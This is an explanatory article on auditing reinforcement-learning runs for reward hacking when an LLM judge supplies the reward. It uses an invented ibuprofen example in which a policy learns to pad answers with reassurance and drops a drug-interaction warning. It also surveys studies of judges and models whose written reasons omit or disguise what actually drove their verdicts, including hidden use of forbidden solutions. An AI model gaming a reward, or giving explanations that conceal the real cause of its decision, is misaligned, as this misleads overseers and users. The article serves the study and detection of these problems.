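# Diagnosing Reward Hacking from Judge Critiques, Policy Outputs, Feature Tests and Judge Internals

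## How a judge's score becomes a training reward, and what an auditor can examine

Reward hacking is a failure in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving each of its attempts a numerical reward. It occurs when the reward rises while what the developer wanted to measure stays the same or gets worse. The problem has taken a particular form in language models because developers now use one model to grade another. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether a paragraph of medical advice is good, so the developer has a second model score the paragraph and trains the first model to score higher.

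The model in training is the *policy*, and the model that grades its answers is the *judge*. Many judges also write a *critique*, a few sentences explaining each score. An *auditor* is anyone who wants to know whether a policy has hacked its reward. Critiques are appealing evidence for an auditor because they are in plain language and every answer has one. How far an auditor can rely on them depends on how the score is produced and what other evidence is available.

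### From prompt to policy update

Suppose a developer trains a policy to answer health questions, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. In one prompt, a user who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache.

The policy writes several answers to this prompt, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The judge reads the prompt with one answer at a time and writes a critique ending in a score, which the training program extracts from the text. The program then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and moves on to the next prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They went through 12,519 medical prompts five times, with 16 answers per prompt on each pass, for a total of about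 a million graded answers in one training run.

Their update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the formula for an answer's *advantage*:

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

Here *r* is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose four answers to the ibuprofen question score 6, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation about 1.22, so the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. The update raises the probability of the whole 9-point answer, word by word, and cannot single out the sentence that earned the points. A second term in the objective penalises the policy for drifting from its starting model, though Mahmoud and colleagues gave that term a weight of only 0.01.

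The critique appears nowhere in the formula. Whatever the judge writes about an answer, only the number reaches the policy.

Early in training, the policy in the example gives this answer:

> Ibuprofen is not the best choice with lisinopril. It can raise your blood pressure, and the two together can strain your kidneys. Paracetamol is usually safer for a headache. You need medical help today if the headache is sudden and severe or your vision changes.

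The judge writes "Accurate and clear, but brief" and gives it a 6. A few hundred updates later, the same prompt produces this:

> It is completely understandable to feel worried, and you are doing the right thing by asking. Please be reassured that headaches are very common and nearly always harmless. Ibuprofen is a trusted pain reliever that millions of people use. Many things can bring on a headache, including stress, poor sleep, dehydration, skipped meals and long hours at a screen, so it may help to rest, drink some water and be kind to yourself. Everyone is different, and a healthcare professional can give you advice that fits your situation. You are taking great care of your health, and you are not alone in this.

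The answer scores 9, with this critique: "A thorough and compassionate response. It takes the user's worry seriously, covers the common causes of headache and recommends professional advice." Each remark fits something in the answer. But the policy has learned to add reassurance and length, and the answer no longer includes the warning about lisinopril, which was what the user needed.

### Judges with and without critiques

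The judge in the example writes its critique before its score. Other designs leave an auditor with less text to read, or with text that is a different kind of evidence.

Some judges give only a number. In the older design, which Wang and colleagues call a discriminative reward model, engineers take a language model and replace its last step, the choice of the next word, with a formula that turns its final layer of activations into a single number. They train it on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. The loss for each pair is −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the numbers for the preferred and rejected answers and σ is now the logistic function, which maps any value to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as *r*₁ − *r*₂ grows. An ordinary language model can also serve as a number-only judge if its prompt allows only a number. The training judge in *DEEPRUBRIC*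 (2026), a project on research agents, returns only a whole number from 0 to 4.

A critique-first judge writes its critique before its score. Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges fill in a field named "explanation", then a true-or-false field named "criteria_met". The order matters because a language model writes from left to right and bases each new word on the text so far, so a critique written first can influence the score.

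A verdict-first judge gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have produced the verdict. The prompt template in *The Silent Judge* (2025), for example, requires the number of the better response and then a brief "reason". *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a critique-first judge's text may also justify a decision that has other causes.

Developers mix these designs, sometimes within one model's training. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports using a discriminative reward model for creative writing and general questions, and a judge that reasons before its verdict for science and mathematics. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, describes a reasoning judge that compares each answer to an open-ended prompt with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the new answer wins. The training program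 converts this confidence into a win rate, which becomes the reward. The confidence score also includes a length penalty. In the medical example, such a penalty would have reduced the reward for padding but not for short reassurances.

An auditor also needs to know how the training program reads the judge, because the same model can be a different kind of judge depending on the readout. To save computing time, a program can skip the critique and take the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token (a word or piece of a word). *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three judges from the Qwen3 family did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of answer pairs. Across all those pairs, swapping the order of the two answers switched the verdict forced from the first token to the other answer 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the verdict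 taken after the judge had written its text. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent across the board when told to give the verdict with no explanation. So an auditor who asks a number-only judge to explain its score afterward is, in effect, studying a different judge from the one that trained the policy.

### True quality, bias and noise

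The two scores in the example, 6 and 9, do not show on their face that anything has gone wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who built a training environment with planted exploits, split a judge's score into parts that make the problem easier to state:

score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is how well the answer does what the developer wanted. Bias is the sum of the points that the judge adds or takes away for features that should not count. Noise is the part that changes when the same judge grades the same answer again. Since the example is invented, the parts can have values:

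| | True quality | Bias | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answer | 6.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 6 |
| Late answer | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 9 |

In these terms, reward hacking occurs when the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. This strict definition excludes runs in which true quality also rises. If the late answer had a true quality of 7 and still received 4.5 points of bias, the run would not count as reward hacking, even though most of the apparent improvement would come from bias.

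Putting the three parts into the GRPO formula shows which errors do damage. A judge that gave every answer two points too many would do no harm, because the formula subtracts the group's mean. Noise favours different answers at different times, so much of it cancels out over many updates. The damage comes from bias that differs between the answers in a group, because it pushes the policy in the same direction every time. The formula also implies that the policy cannot learn an exploit, meaning a feature that earns reward it should not earn, until at least one of its sampled answers contains it.

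Bias in this sense need not be a mistake by the judge. Many judges work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum, Σ *w*·*s*, in which *s* is the score on one criterion and *w* its weight. Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question lists "acknowledges the user's worry" and "recommends professional advice" but has no line about drug interactions. A judge that applied it perfectly would give the late answer full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues keep these two sources of error apart, the judge that misapplies a rubric and the rubric that omits something important, because a better judge cures only the former. (The term reward hacking also covers things like tampering with software tests or with the environment in which code runs, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap*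 (2026) points out. A judge that only reads text leaves less room for those.)

The training log records only the total score. A score of 9 could be 4 + 4.5 + 0.5, or it could be 8.5 + 0 + 0.5, which would mean an excellent answer and an unbiased judge. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of true quality, which for medical advice means having clinicians read answers. They could read only a small sample of the million answers in a run, and where they disagreed, the true quality would still be uncertain. A cheaper substitute is a *reference judge*, a stronger model or panel of models that takes no part in training and regrades some of the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three and describe it as a stronger reference but "not ground truth", since the panel may share blind spots with the judge it checks.

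### Four things to examine

Policy papers on auditing classify access by what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access covers logs, code and training details. These categories describe access to a single model, but reward hacking involves both a policy and a judge. Access to the policy does not include access to the judge, and sometimes even the developer has only limited access to the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as one of their training judges. OpenAI offers that model only as a service, so they could not have examined its weights or activations.

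**Critiques.** An auditor can read the critiques only if the developer saved them in the training log, and the developer may not have. The log that Wang, Hao and colleagues prepared for their automated detector held the training step, prompt, output, score and rubric, but no critiques. An auditor who can query the judge can generate new critiques, but each will come with a new score, which can differ from the one that shaped the policy. An auditor can use critiques to learn which reasons the judge gives and whether those reasons change during training. A *faithful* critique names what caused the score, while a merely *plausible* one reads like a good reason. The word "thorough" in the example is hard to classify because it may be praise for coverage that the answer lacks, or the closest the judge comes to writing that it rewards length.

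**High-reward outputs.** The auditor needs only the log of answers and scores, not access to the judge. To see what the policy now does when it scores well, the auditor compares the highest-scoring answers from late in training with the highest-scoring early ones and looks for what has become common. After a dozen late answers to health questions, the sympathetic opening and the list of everyday causes would be hard to miss. The auditor might also notice a repeated phrase that doesn't raise the score, since GRPO reinforces whole answers and harmless habits can spread along with the ones that do.

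**Feature tests.** To find out whether a feature really earns points, the auditor changes it and has the judge score the answer again, which takes black-box access to the judge. In the example, the auditor deletes the reassuring sentences from the late answer and submits both versions several times to average out the noise. If the deletion leaves the true quality of the advice as it was, then

score with − score without = bias with − bias without + noise

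and true quality, the quantity nobody could observe, drops out. A fall from 9 to 7 would make reassurance a *driver* of the score, a feature that causally changes it. Two cautions apply. The deletion also made the answer shorter, so some of the two points may belong to length. And a driver is only an exploit if it should not count: a warning about lisinopril ought to raise the score. Feature tests are also limited to features that somebody already suspects, which is one reason to read critiques and outputs beforehand.

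**Activations.** As a judge reads an answer, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, which the next layer takes as input. An auditor with white-box access can record these activations and train a *probe* on them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define an auditor's probe as a model that estimates the property of interest from whatever the auditor can obtain from the audited system. The auditor fits the probe on labelled examples and tests it on examples held back. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained to detect lies by large language models had between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters, against tens of billions in the models themselves. For the medical judge, the labels would mark which answers contain empty reassurance. If a probe sorts new answers correctly, the judge's activations carry this information, even if no critique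 mentions it. The score may still not depend on it, because a model can represent a feature without using it. To find out whether it does, the auditor has to alter the activations and see whether the score changes.

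## Why a critique may not state what caused the score

The judge in the ibuprofen example called the late answer "thorough and compassionate". That critique is plausible, but its claims about the answer may be false, and it is faithful only if the qualities it names caused the judge to give a 9.

A critique can be true without being faithful, or vice versa. Suppose the judge misread the late answer as containing a warning about lisinopril and added three points for it. A critique praising the warning would be false but faithful. Now suppose the answer's length caused the three-point increase, but the critique praised the answer for recommending that the user see a professional, which it does. That critique would be true but unfaithful. Checking a critique against the answer tests only whether the critique is true.

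### Four cases

How much a critique helps an auditor depends on how it goes wrong. The table gives four possible critiques of the late answer, which is padded and no longer includes the warning.

| Case | Example | Do critiques alone expose the exploit? | Do critiques read beside the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted driver: length earned the points and the critique never mentions it | "Kind, with sensible advice." | No | Rarely |
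| Disguised driver: length earned the points and the critique presents it as a merit | "Very thorough." | They give a hint | Usually |
| False claim: the judge credits something that isn't there | "Explains the risk with lisinopril." | No | Yes, if the reader checks the claim |
| Missing criterion: every claim is true, but the criteria leave out drug interactions | "Acknowledges the worry and recommends professional advice." | No | Only if the reader knows what the answer needed |

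In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to two answers, such as a date of 1950 to one and 2025 to the other, and then swapped the labels. The swap changed some of each judge's verdicts, but most of the written reasons were only about the answers' content. Reading the answers more closely would not have revealed the cause, because the labels were not part of them. In training, the exploit has to be in the policy's output, so it is visible to an auditor. But an answer from late in training can have a dozen visible features, and a critique that mentions none of them does not help the auditor tell which one raised the score.

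When the cause of a score appears in a critique under a better-sounding name, the wording still points roughly towards it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) padded one of two summaries with redundant text to see whether judges would reward the length and explain it as "detail". When five small judges gave a verdict with a brief explanation, between 30% and 55% of the explanations, depending on the judge, used language that fitted the padding. An auditor who saw "thorough" spread through the critiques during training would therefore have a reason to look at length. Real improvements in coverage would spread the same word, so the critiques alone can't show which happened. The late answer can, because it spends a long sentence on everyday causes of headache and never mentions lisinopril.

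False claims are harder to spot from the critiques because they read like good reasons. In an example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge compared two accounts of the French Revolution, wrote that both were factually correct, and preferred one for its structure. A human annotator had faulted the other for historical inaccuracies. Anyone checking the judge's claim would need to know some history. Claims about code are easier to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a critic model that objected to correct programs after tracing their steps wrongly. Running such a program would refute the objection.

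Even a careful check of a critique's claims can miss a criterion that the critique leaves out. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the task was to comfort a friend who had lost a job. The judge preferred a breezy message because the other message's "I'm so sorry to hear" might sound too sombre. That may be true, but the human annotator objected that the breezy message dismissed the friend's pain. Checking the remark about tone would not reveal that objection.

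*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scores critiques on three measures that separate some of these failures. *Soundness* measures whether the claims have support, which addresses false claims. *Coverage* addresses missing criteria. A second model lists the important issues after seeing the question and both answers but not the critique, and the critique gets credit for each issue it deals with. *Decision support* measures whether the supported claims are enough to justify the verdict. An auditor could use all three, but they assess the critique's argument, not its influence on the judge, so a critique could score full marks on each even when length had decided the verdict.

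### How the score and the critique come apart

The simplest reason is that some judges give the verdict before the critique, so they can write whatever explanation fits it. The explanation may still be accurate, since the answer is still in the judge's context, but the procedure doesn't ensure that. Marioriyad and colleagues had judges fill in a field for the selected response and then one for the reason, so the omissions they found come from verdict-first judges.

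Tapwal and colleagues tried the opposite order, with judges first writing notes on each criterion with quotations, then scoring the summaries from those notes alone, without adding evidence. Under the padding test, 15% to 26% of the explanations fitted the padding, compared with the 30% to 55% for the plain prompt. The share was highest, at 48% to 70%, for a third prompt that only listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as things to consider. The verdict still comes before the explanation in that prompt's printed template, which may be part of the reason. The judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking of the prompts is more useful than the exact percentages.

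A critique written first can influence the verdict without determining it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied judges that compare a factual claim with evidence and may answer that the evidence conflicts. In one condition, the judge listed the evidence on each side and then gave a verdict with the list in view. On claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its list contained evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts. Some of these verdicts could be defensible, since a judge may weigh opposing evidence and reject it. Nobody has independently validated the dataset's "conflicting" labels, either. Still, a reader who saw only the lists would often have expected a different verdict.

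Xu also recorded the probability that one judge, gpt-oss-120b, assigned to its verdict after reasoning in prose. Across 279 responses, that probability never fell below 0.99998. So the verdict was settled at some point while the judge was writing the prose, even though lists of evidence in the other experiment often hadn't settled it. The text doesn't show which of the stated reasons, if any, caused the verdict.

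Some judges' verdicts may depend little on the critique. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that judges became less consistent without a critique, but there were exceptions among the strongest judges. On the harder comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 stayed stable or even improved, while the weaker Qwen3-30B became much less stable. This is only suggestive, because a judge could be equally consistent with and without a critique and still give different verdicts. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) describes an extreme case, a fact-checking model called LLaDA that fills in words throughout the text in repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. Even when the prompt put the justification first, LLaDA settled its verdict within the first few passes, well before the justification was complete.

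The training program can further weaken the link between critique and score by averaging the judge's possible scores. Instead of using the single score that the judge would write, some programs take the mean over all possible scores, Σ *s*·*p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the judge gives to score *s*. If a judge puts 20% on 7, 50% on 8 and 30% on 9, the reward is 8.1. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that written reasoning often narrows the distribution until its mean is close to the most likely score, so averaging has little effect when one critique comes before the score. The same paper found that leaving out the reasoning often made the judge more accurate, which gives developers a reason to compute rewards without a critique.

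A bigger problem is that the reward may be an average of scores from several critiques. If the judge grades the late answer four times and gives it 6, 8, 9 and 9, the reward is 8. The judge may complain about the missing warning only in the critique that ended in a 6. If the log keeps just one of the four critiques, the auditor reads a text that accounts for at most a quarter of the reward.

A mismatch can also arise within a single response. Villuri and colleagues found that on 15 of 271 pairs, Qwen3-4B opened with the letter of one answer but concluded its argument in favor of the other. A program that read only the opening letter would record a verdict that contradicts the rest of the response.

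The way developers train judges does little to correct any of this. They commonly reward a judge for choosing the answer that people preferred. Sun and colleagues write this reward as

*R* = E[ π(*v*\* | ξ) ]

where ξ is the pair of answers with its question, *v*\* is the correct verdict, and π is the probability that the judge reaches it. The critique has dropped out, because that probability adds up every critique that could lead to *v*\*. Two judges that are right equally often get the same reward, even if one gives good reasons and the other invents them. Wang and colleagues, the team behind the French Revolution example, add that the choice has only two options, so a guess is right half the time. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in mathematics, where there are many wrong ones.

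When only the verdict is rewarded, a judge that writes its critique first has some incentive to write text that helps it choose correctly, but none to disclose a shortcut that works just as well undisclosed. Some developers therefore reward the reasons too, although *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* warns that rewarding only the reasons produces verdicts that contradict them.

### What models detect and what they state

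In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI measured a related gap. They trained models on human examples of three tasks: summarising part of a passage, deciding whether a summary had flaws, and writing a critique pointing out a flaw. In one example, the passage is about a king named Steve, the summary places him in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. Because one model learned all the tasks together, the researchers expected it to have access, when writing critiques, to any flaw it could recognise when judging summaries.

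To compare detection with critique, they chose between two of the model's answers in two ways. The detection method kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the critique method, the model criticised both answers, people rated how valid and severe the criticisms were, and the answer that fared better under those ratings was kept. If detection chose better answers, the model was detecting problems that its critiques did not convey.

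Choosing summaries by detection worked better than choosing them by critique, by about the same margin for small and large models. Detection also did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a program checked the critiques, but critiques did better on addition and a reading-comprehension test. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task.

In the result on summaries, the model may not have had a clear objection to leave out. Saunders and colleagues point out that the detector might have recognised a particular human writer's style and guessed that this person's summaries tended to be flawed. It would then have been using a shortcut that it could not turn into a valid criticism. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) later found a similar gap inside judges, where probes on the activations often picked the better answer when the judges' verdicts did not.

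In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for unstated influences on models' answers. They added a hint to a question, checked whether the model's answer moved towards the hinted option, and looked for the hint in the model's written reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the hints shifted the answers substantially but the reasoning did not mention them, and describes the study as the founding demonstration of this in modern language models. Later experiments found the same in models trained to reason at length, some of which denied seeing any hint when it had demonstrably affected their answer.

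Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced the basic result with three small models on multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. But they argue that such reasoning may be incomplete without being misleading, because a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer. When they replaced reasoning that left out the hint with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so the reasoning mattered to the answer in those cases.

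They also generated the reasoning 16 times per question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once for close to 90% of the questions. If every question had the same chance of a mention, a chance of about 13% per attempt would be enough to produce that result, and an auditor reading one logged critique per answer would see the influence mentioned only about 13% of the time. The other two models stayed below 50% even with 16 attempts, and extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or was a black square beside an option. Generating more critiques might therefore reveal the kind of influence that a model sometimes mentions, such as an expert's view. These experiments don't show whether length or flattery is that kind of influence for a judge.

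### Preference training and the account a model gives of itself

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, suspected that such omissions come from preference training, which steers a model towards responses that a reward model scores highly. The explanations they studied were a policy's accounts of its own answers rather than a judge's critiques, and the two reward models returned only a number.

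In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B solved algebra problems with a "math book" in its prompt. The book contained the solution to the problem it was solving and an instruction not to use the solutions. A control version replaced the solution with an unrelated one. In a second test, the model filled a gap in a sentence with "his" or "her" after being told not to rely on stereotypes about a profession mentioned in the sentence. The control replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

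The model used the forbidden solution even before any preference training. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher than in the control, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points. The reward models had no access to how the policy had reached an answer, so a correct response that didn't mention the solution scored well, while one that mentioned using it lost points for breaking the instruction.

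The researchers then let the larger reward model pick the best of 16 responses. In the algebra test, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while mentions of the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the gain was legitimate, because picking the best of 16 also raised accuracy in the control, and the gap between the test and the control narrowed from 18.8 points to 15.0. The pronoun test gives clearer evidence, because stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% and the gap from the control widened from 7.6 points to 20.9. The share of explanations that acknowledged the stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

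Training on the reward models' preferences had mixed effects. Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the cued answer only when the cue was present and did not mention the cue. The share of unfaithful explanations rose in six of eight comparisons. The largest rise was from 14.1% to 25.0%, in the pronoun test with the larger reward model. With the smaller reward model, the share in the same test fell to 9.8%. The effect evidently depends on what a particular reward model scores highly.

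To fix this, the researchers removed the cue and checked whether the policy's answer changed. If it did, they added a sentence to the original response stating that the policy had used the cue, so that the reward model could penalise hidden use as well as open use. Training on these corrected preferences reduced the rate from 25.0% to 7.5%.

The same incentive could affect judges. A judge built from an ordinary chat model has usually been through preference training, and if its prompt forbids it to reward length, it is in much the same position as the policy with the math book. But Ferreira and colleagues did not test a judge, and critiquing someone else's answer may differ from explaining one's own.

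### What silence is worth

An auditor who reads a critique and finds no mention of a suspected feature has learned something, but perhaps very little. Suppose the feature is the sympathetic opening, and the auditor starts with a 30% chance that it drives the score. Let *d* be the probability that a critique mentions the opening if it is a driver, and *n* the probability if it is not. Bayes' rule gives the chance that remains after a silent critique:

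P(driver | silence) = 0.3(1 − *d*) / [0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7(1 − *n*)]

The mention rates below are illustrative.

| *d* | *n* | Chance of a driver after silence | Chance after a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 30% | 46% |
| 57% | 5% | 16% | 83% |
| 60% | 50% | 26% | 34% |

When critiques rarely mention drivers, silence about a feature leaves the chance that it is a driver at 30%. When they mention drivers often and other features seldom, silence roughly halves that chance and a mention raises it to 83%. The 57% corresponds to a rate that Marioriyad and colleagues measured for one judge's mentions of dates, though the same judge's rate on creative writing was only 5% and most other judges' rates were zero. The last row shows the difficulty with disguised drivers. If the auditor counts "thorough" as a mention of length, mentions become common, but judges also use the word for answers that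 really are thorough, so neither a mention nor silence changes the chance much.

Reading more critiques doesn't necessarily help. At rates of 57% and 5%, five critiques that don't mention the opening would push the chance that it raised the score below 1% if each were independent evidence. But one judge wrote all five, and it may have a habit of never mentioning openings. Suppose the auditor thinks the judge is equally likely to have this habit or to follow the 57% and 5% rates. Five critiques without a mention then lower the chance to about 20%, but after fifty it is back up to 28%. Even a judge that mentioned openings only 5% of the time would probably have done so by then, so fifty critiques without a mention are mainly evidence of the habit, and a judge with that habit would leave the opening out whether or not it earned points.

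## Experiments that plant a cue and check whether the critique mentions it

Researchers plant a cue, an irrelevant signal they control, to measure how often judges mention what changes their scores. They usually use the label swap described earlier, where invented labels such as dates are swapped between two answers. Nothing else in the prompt changes, so if the verdict changes, the labels caused it. Researchers then check whether the judge's critiques mention the labels.

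### The label swap and its two measures

Marioriyad and colleagues used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair, they added a statement that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. In other versions, they gave the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education, or attributed the text to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. Six judges each picked the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word, so random variation should explain few of the changes in the judges' choices.

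They report a *verdict shift rate* and a *cue acknowledgement rate*. The acknowledgement rate is the share of critiques that refer to the label. The paper defines the shift rate in two ways. In the methods section, it is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the labels swap. In the tables, it is the difference between how often the judge picks the first text when that text has the 2025 label and how often it does so when the text has the 1950 label. Let *a* be the share of pairs where the verdict follows the newer date both times, and *b* the share where it follows the older date both times. Then

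share of verdicts that change = *a* + *b*

figure in the tables = *a* − *b*

Some of the tabulated shifts are negative, which only the second definition allows.

*The Silent Judge* gives the selection rates behind one of these figures. It is an earlier workshop version of the same study, with three of the same authors, and the later paper repeats its recency results for GPT-4o, so it is not a second confirmation. On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time with the 2025 label and 42% with the 1950 label, a shift of 30 points. Between 30 and 86 of every 100 verdicts could have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Even if 86 changed, 58 of those changes would have favored the newer date and 28 the older one, a split that chance would rarely produce. Small shifts are harder to interpret, since even a shift of zero could mean either that the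 label had no effect or that it moved as many verdicts one way as the other.

### Six judges, dates and credentials

All six judges preferred texts with the newer date. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Judge | Factual answers: shift (points) | Critiques mentioning the date | Stories: shift (points) | Critiques mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
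| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, and never mentioned a date on either dataset. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that creative writing amplifies these biases, but every judge in the table shifted less on stories than on the other dataset when the cue was a date.

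On factual answers, the date shifted GPT-4o's and Qwen3's judgments by almost the same amount, but GPT-4o never mentioned it, while Qwen3 did in 57% of its critiques. The rate also varied between datasets for the same judge. On stories, Qwen3 mentioned the date in only 5% of its critiques, though its shift hardly changed. An auditor who measured how often a judge mentioned the date on factual questions could therefore badly misjudge what its silence meant on stories.

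A mention rate of zero is more informative than a rate of 57%. GPT-4o wrote 200 critiques of factual answers under the two label orders and never mentioned the date, so it must have omitted the date whenever the label changed its verdict. Qwen3 mentioned the date in about 114 of 200 critiques. If its verdict changed in 32 of the 100 pairs, the other 68 pairs contain 136 critiques, so all the mentions could have come from pairs where the verdict stayed the same. That is unlikely, but the published averages don't rule it out.

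Labels about education had some of the strongest effects. On stories, Qwen3 shifted by 74 points towards the "educated" author and mentioned education in 13% of its critiques. On factual answers, it mentioned education in 76%. No judge mentioned labels about who or what had written the text more than 2% of the time, although Gemma shifted by 45 points towards human authors on stories. On factual answers, GPT-4o shifted by 7 points for "human" over "unknown" and by 18 for "expert" over "unknown", without mentioning the labels. The critiques didn't mention gender labels either, but the shifts were between −6 and +4 points, so there may have been little to mention.

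The prompt is probably one reason the critiques didn't mention the date. Judges were instructed to consider "correctness and clarity" and, after giving their verdict, to explain briefly why the chosen response was better. Because this instruction was about the text, a judge writing a sentence or two had little reason to discuss a date. A judge asked what had influenced its choice might have answered differently. Using the date also isn't always a mistake, since a 1950 explanation of a medical question may be outdated. But a judge that relies on the date for that reason and writes only about clarity still misleads its reader.

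### Counting only the decisions that changed

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with averages by looking for mentions only where the cue changed the outcome. Its seven models decided on job, loan and university applications rather than judging answers, but the same reasoning applies to judges. A model proposed attributes that might matter, and the pipeline edited each application to add or remove them. An attribute counted as a hidden influence if the changed decisions leaned one way by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of attributes tested, and if the model's reasoning cited the attribute as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Repeating a fact from the application did not count as citing it.

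Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, across 2,500 applications. It cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed. For two applications with identical finances, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when rejecting one and as outweighed by good credit when approving the other. Either explanation alone would look like an ordinary financial argument, so an auditor would need both to see the problem, and a training log doesn't contain such pairs.

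The study's count also depends on what qualifies as a mention. GPT-4.1 mentioned one attribute related to race in 6% of its ordinary responses, and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and the automatic detector tended to count such remarks as citations. The detector agreed with human labels 84% of the time, and its errors were more often false positives than false negatives. A keyword search erred in the same direction in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of whether models acknowledge biasing hints in mathematics problems. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 responses, and all five errors were false positives.

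The six judges in the label-swap study wrote short reasons, and some date from 2024. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict has more room to mention a cue. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested such a judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It classified responses as safe or unsafe, and the cue was a statement in its instructions about the consequences of the scores. When told that models with high safety scores would go to millions of users, the judge called 23.3% of a set of borderline harmful responses unsafe, down from 33.1%. A keyword search of 4,560 pieces of reasoning found no reference to the consequences.

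This would be strong evidence that a cue can influence a judge without appearing in its long reasoning, but there are reasons for doubt. The same statement made the judge slightly stricter, by 2.4 points, on borderline responses from a second dataset. The judge also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some verdicts would have changed anyway. Finding zero mentions is odd too, because the search terms included "production", "permanently" and "consequence", which should turn up by accident somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful content. Their absence suggests that the search may not have covered the full reasoning. The detailed results for this judge also add up to only 3,460 judgments.

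There is better evidence that reasoning makes cues less influential. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that turning on a model's thinking mode raised its consistency on a test of verbosity bias from 73.9% to 83.5%. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) varied the demographic details in moral scenarios. For GPT-5.5, this changed the verdict in 20% of scenarios without thinking and 10% with it. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the share fell from 30% to 10%. Turning on thinking also changed which ethical framework the models appealed to, and did so more often than it changed their verdicts.

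Whether models disclose the remaining influence is a separate question. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, with a similar model without that training. On loans, they found the same number of hidden influences in both. Nobody appears to have repeated the label swap on 2026 judges while also counting how often the critiques mention the label.

### Cue invariance, and critiques that change when verdicts don't

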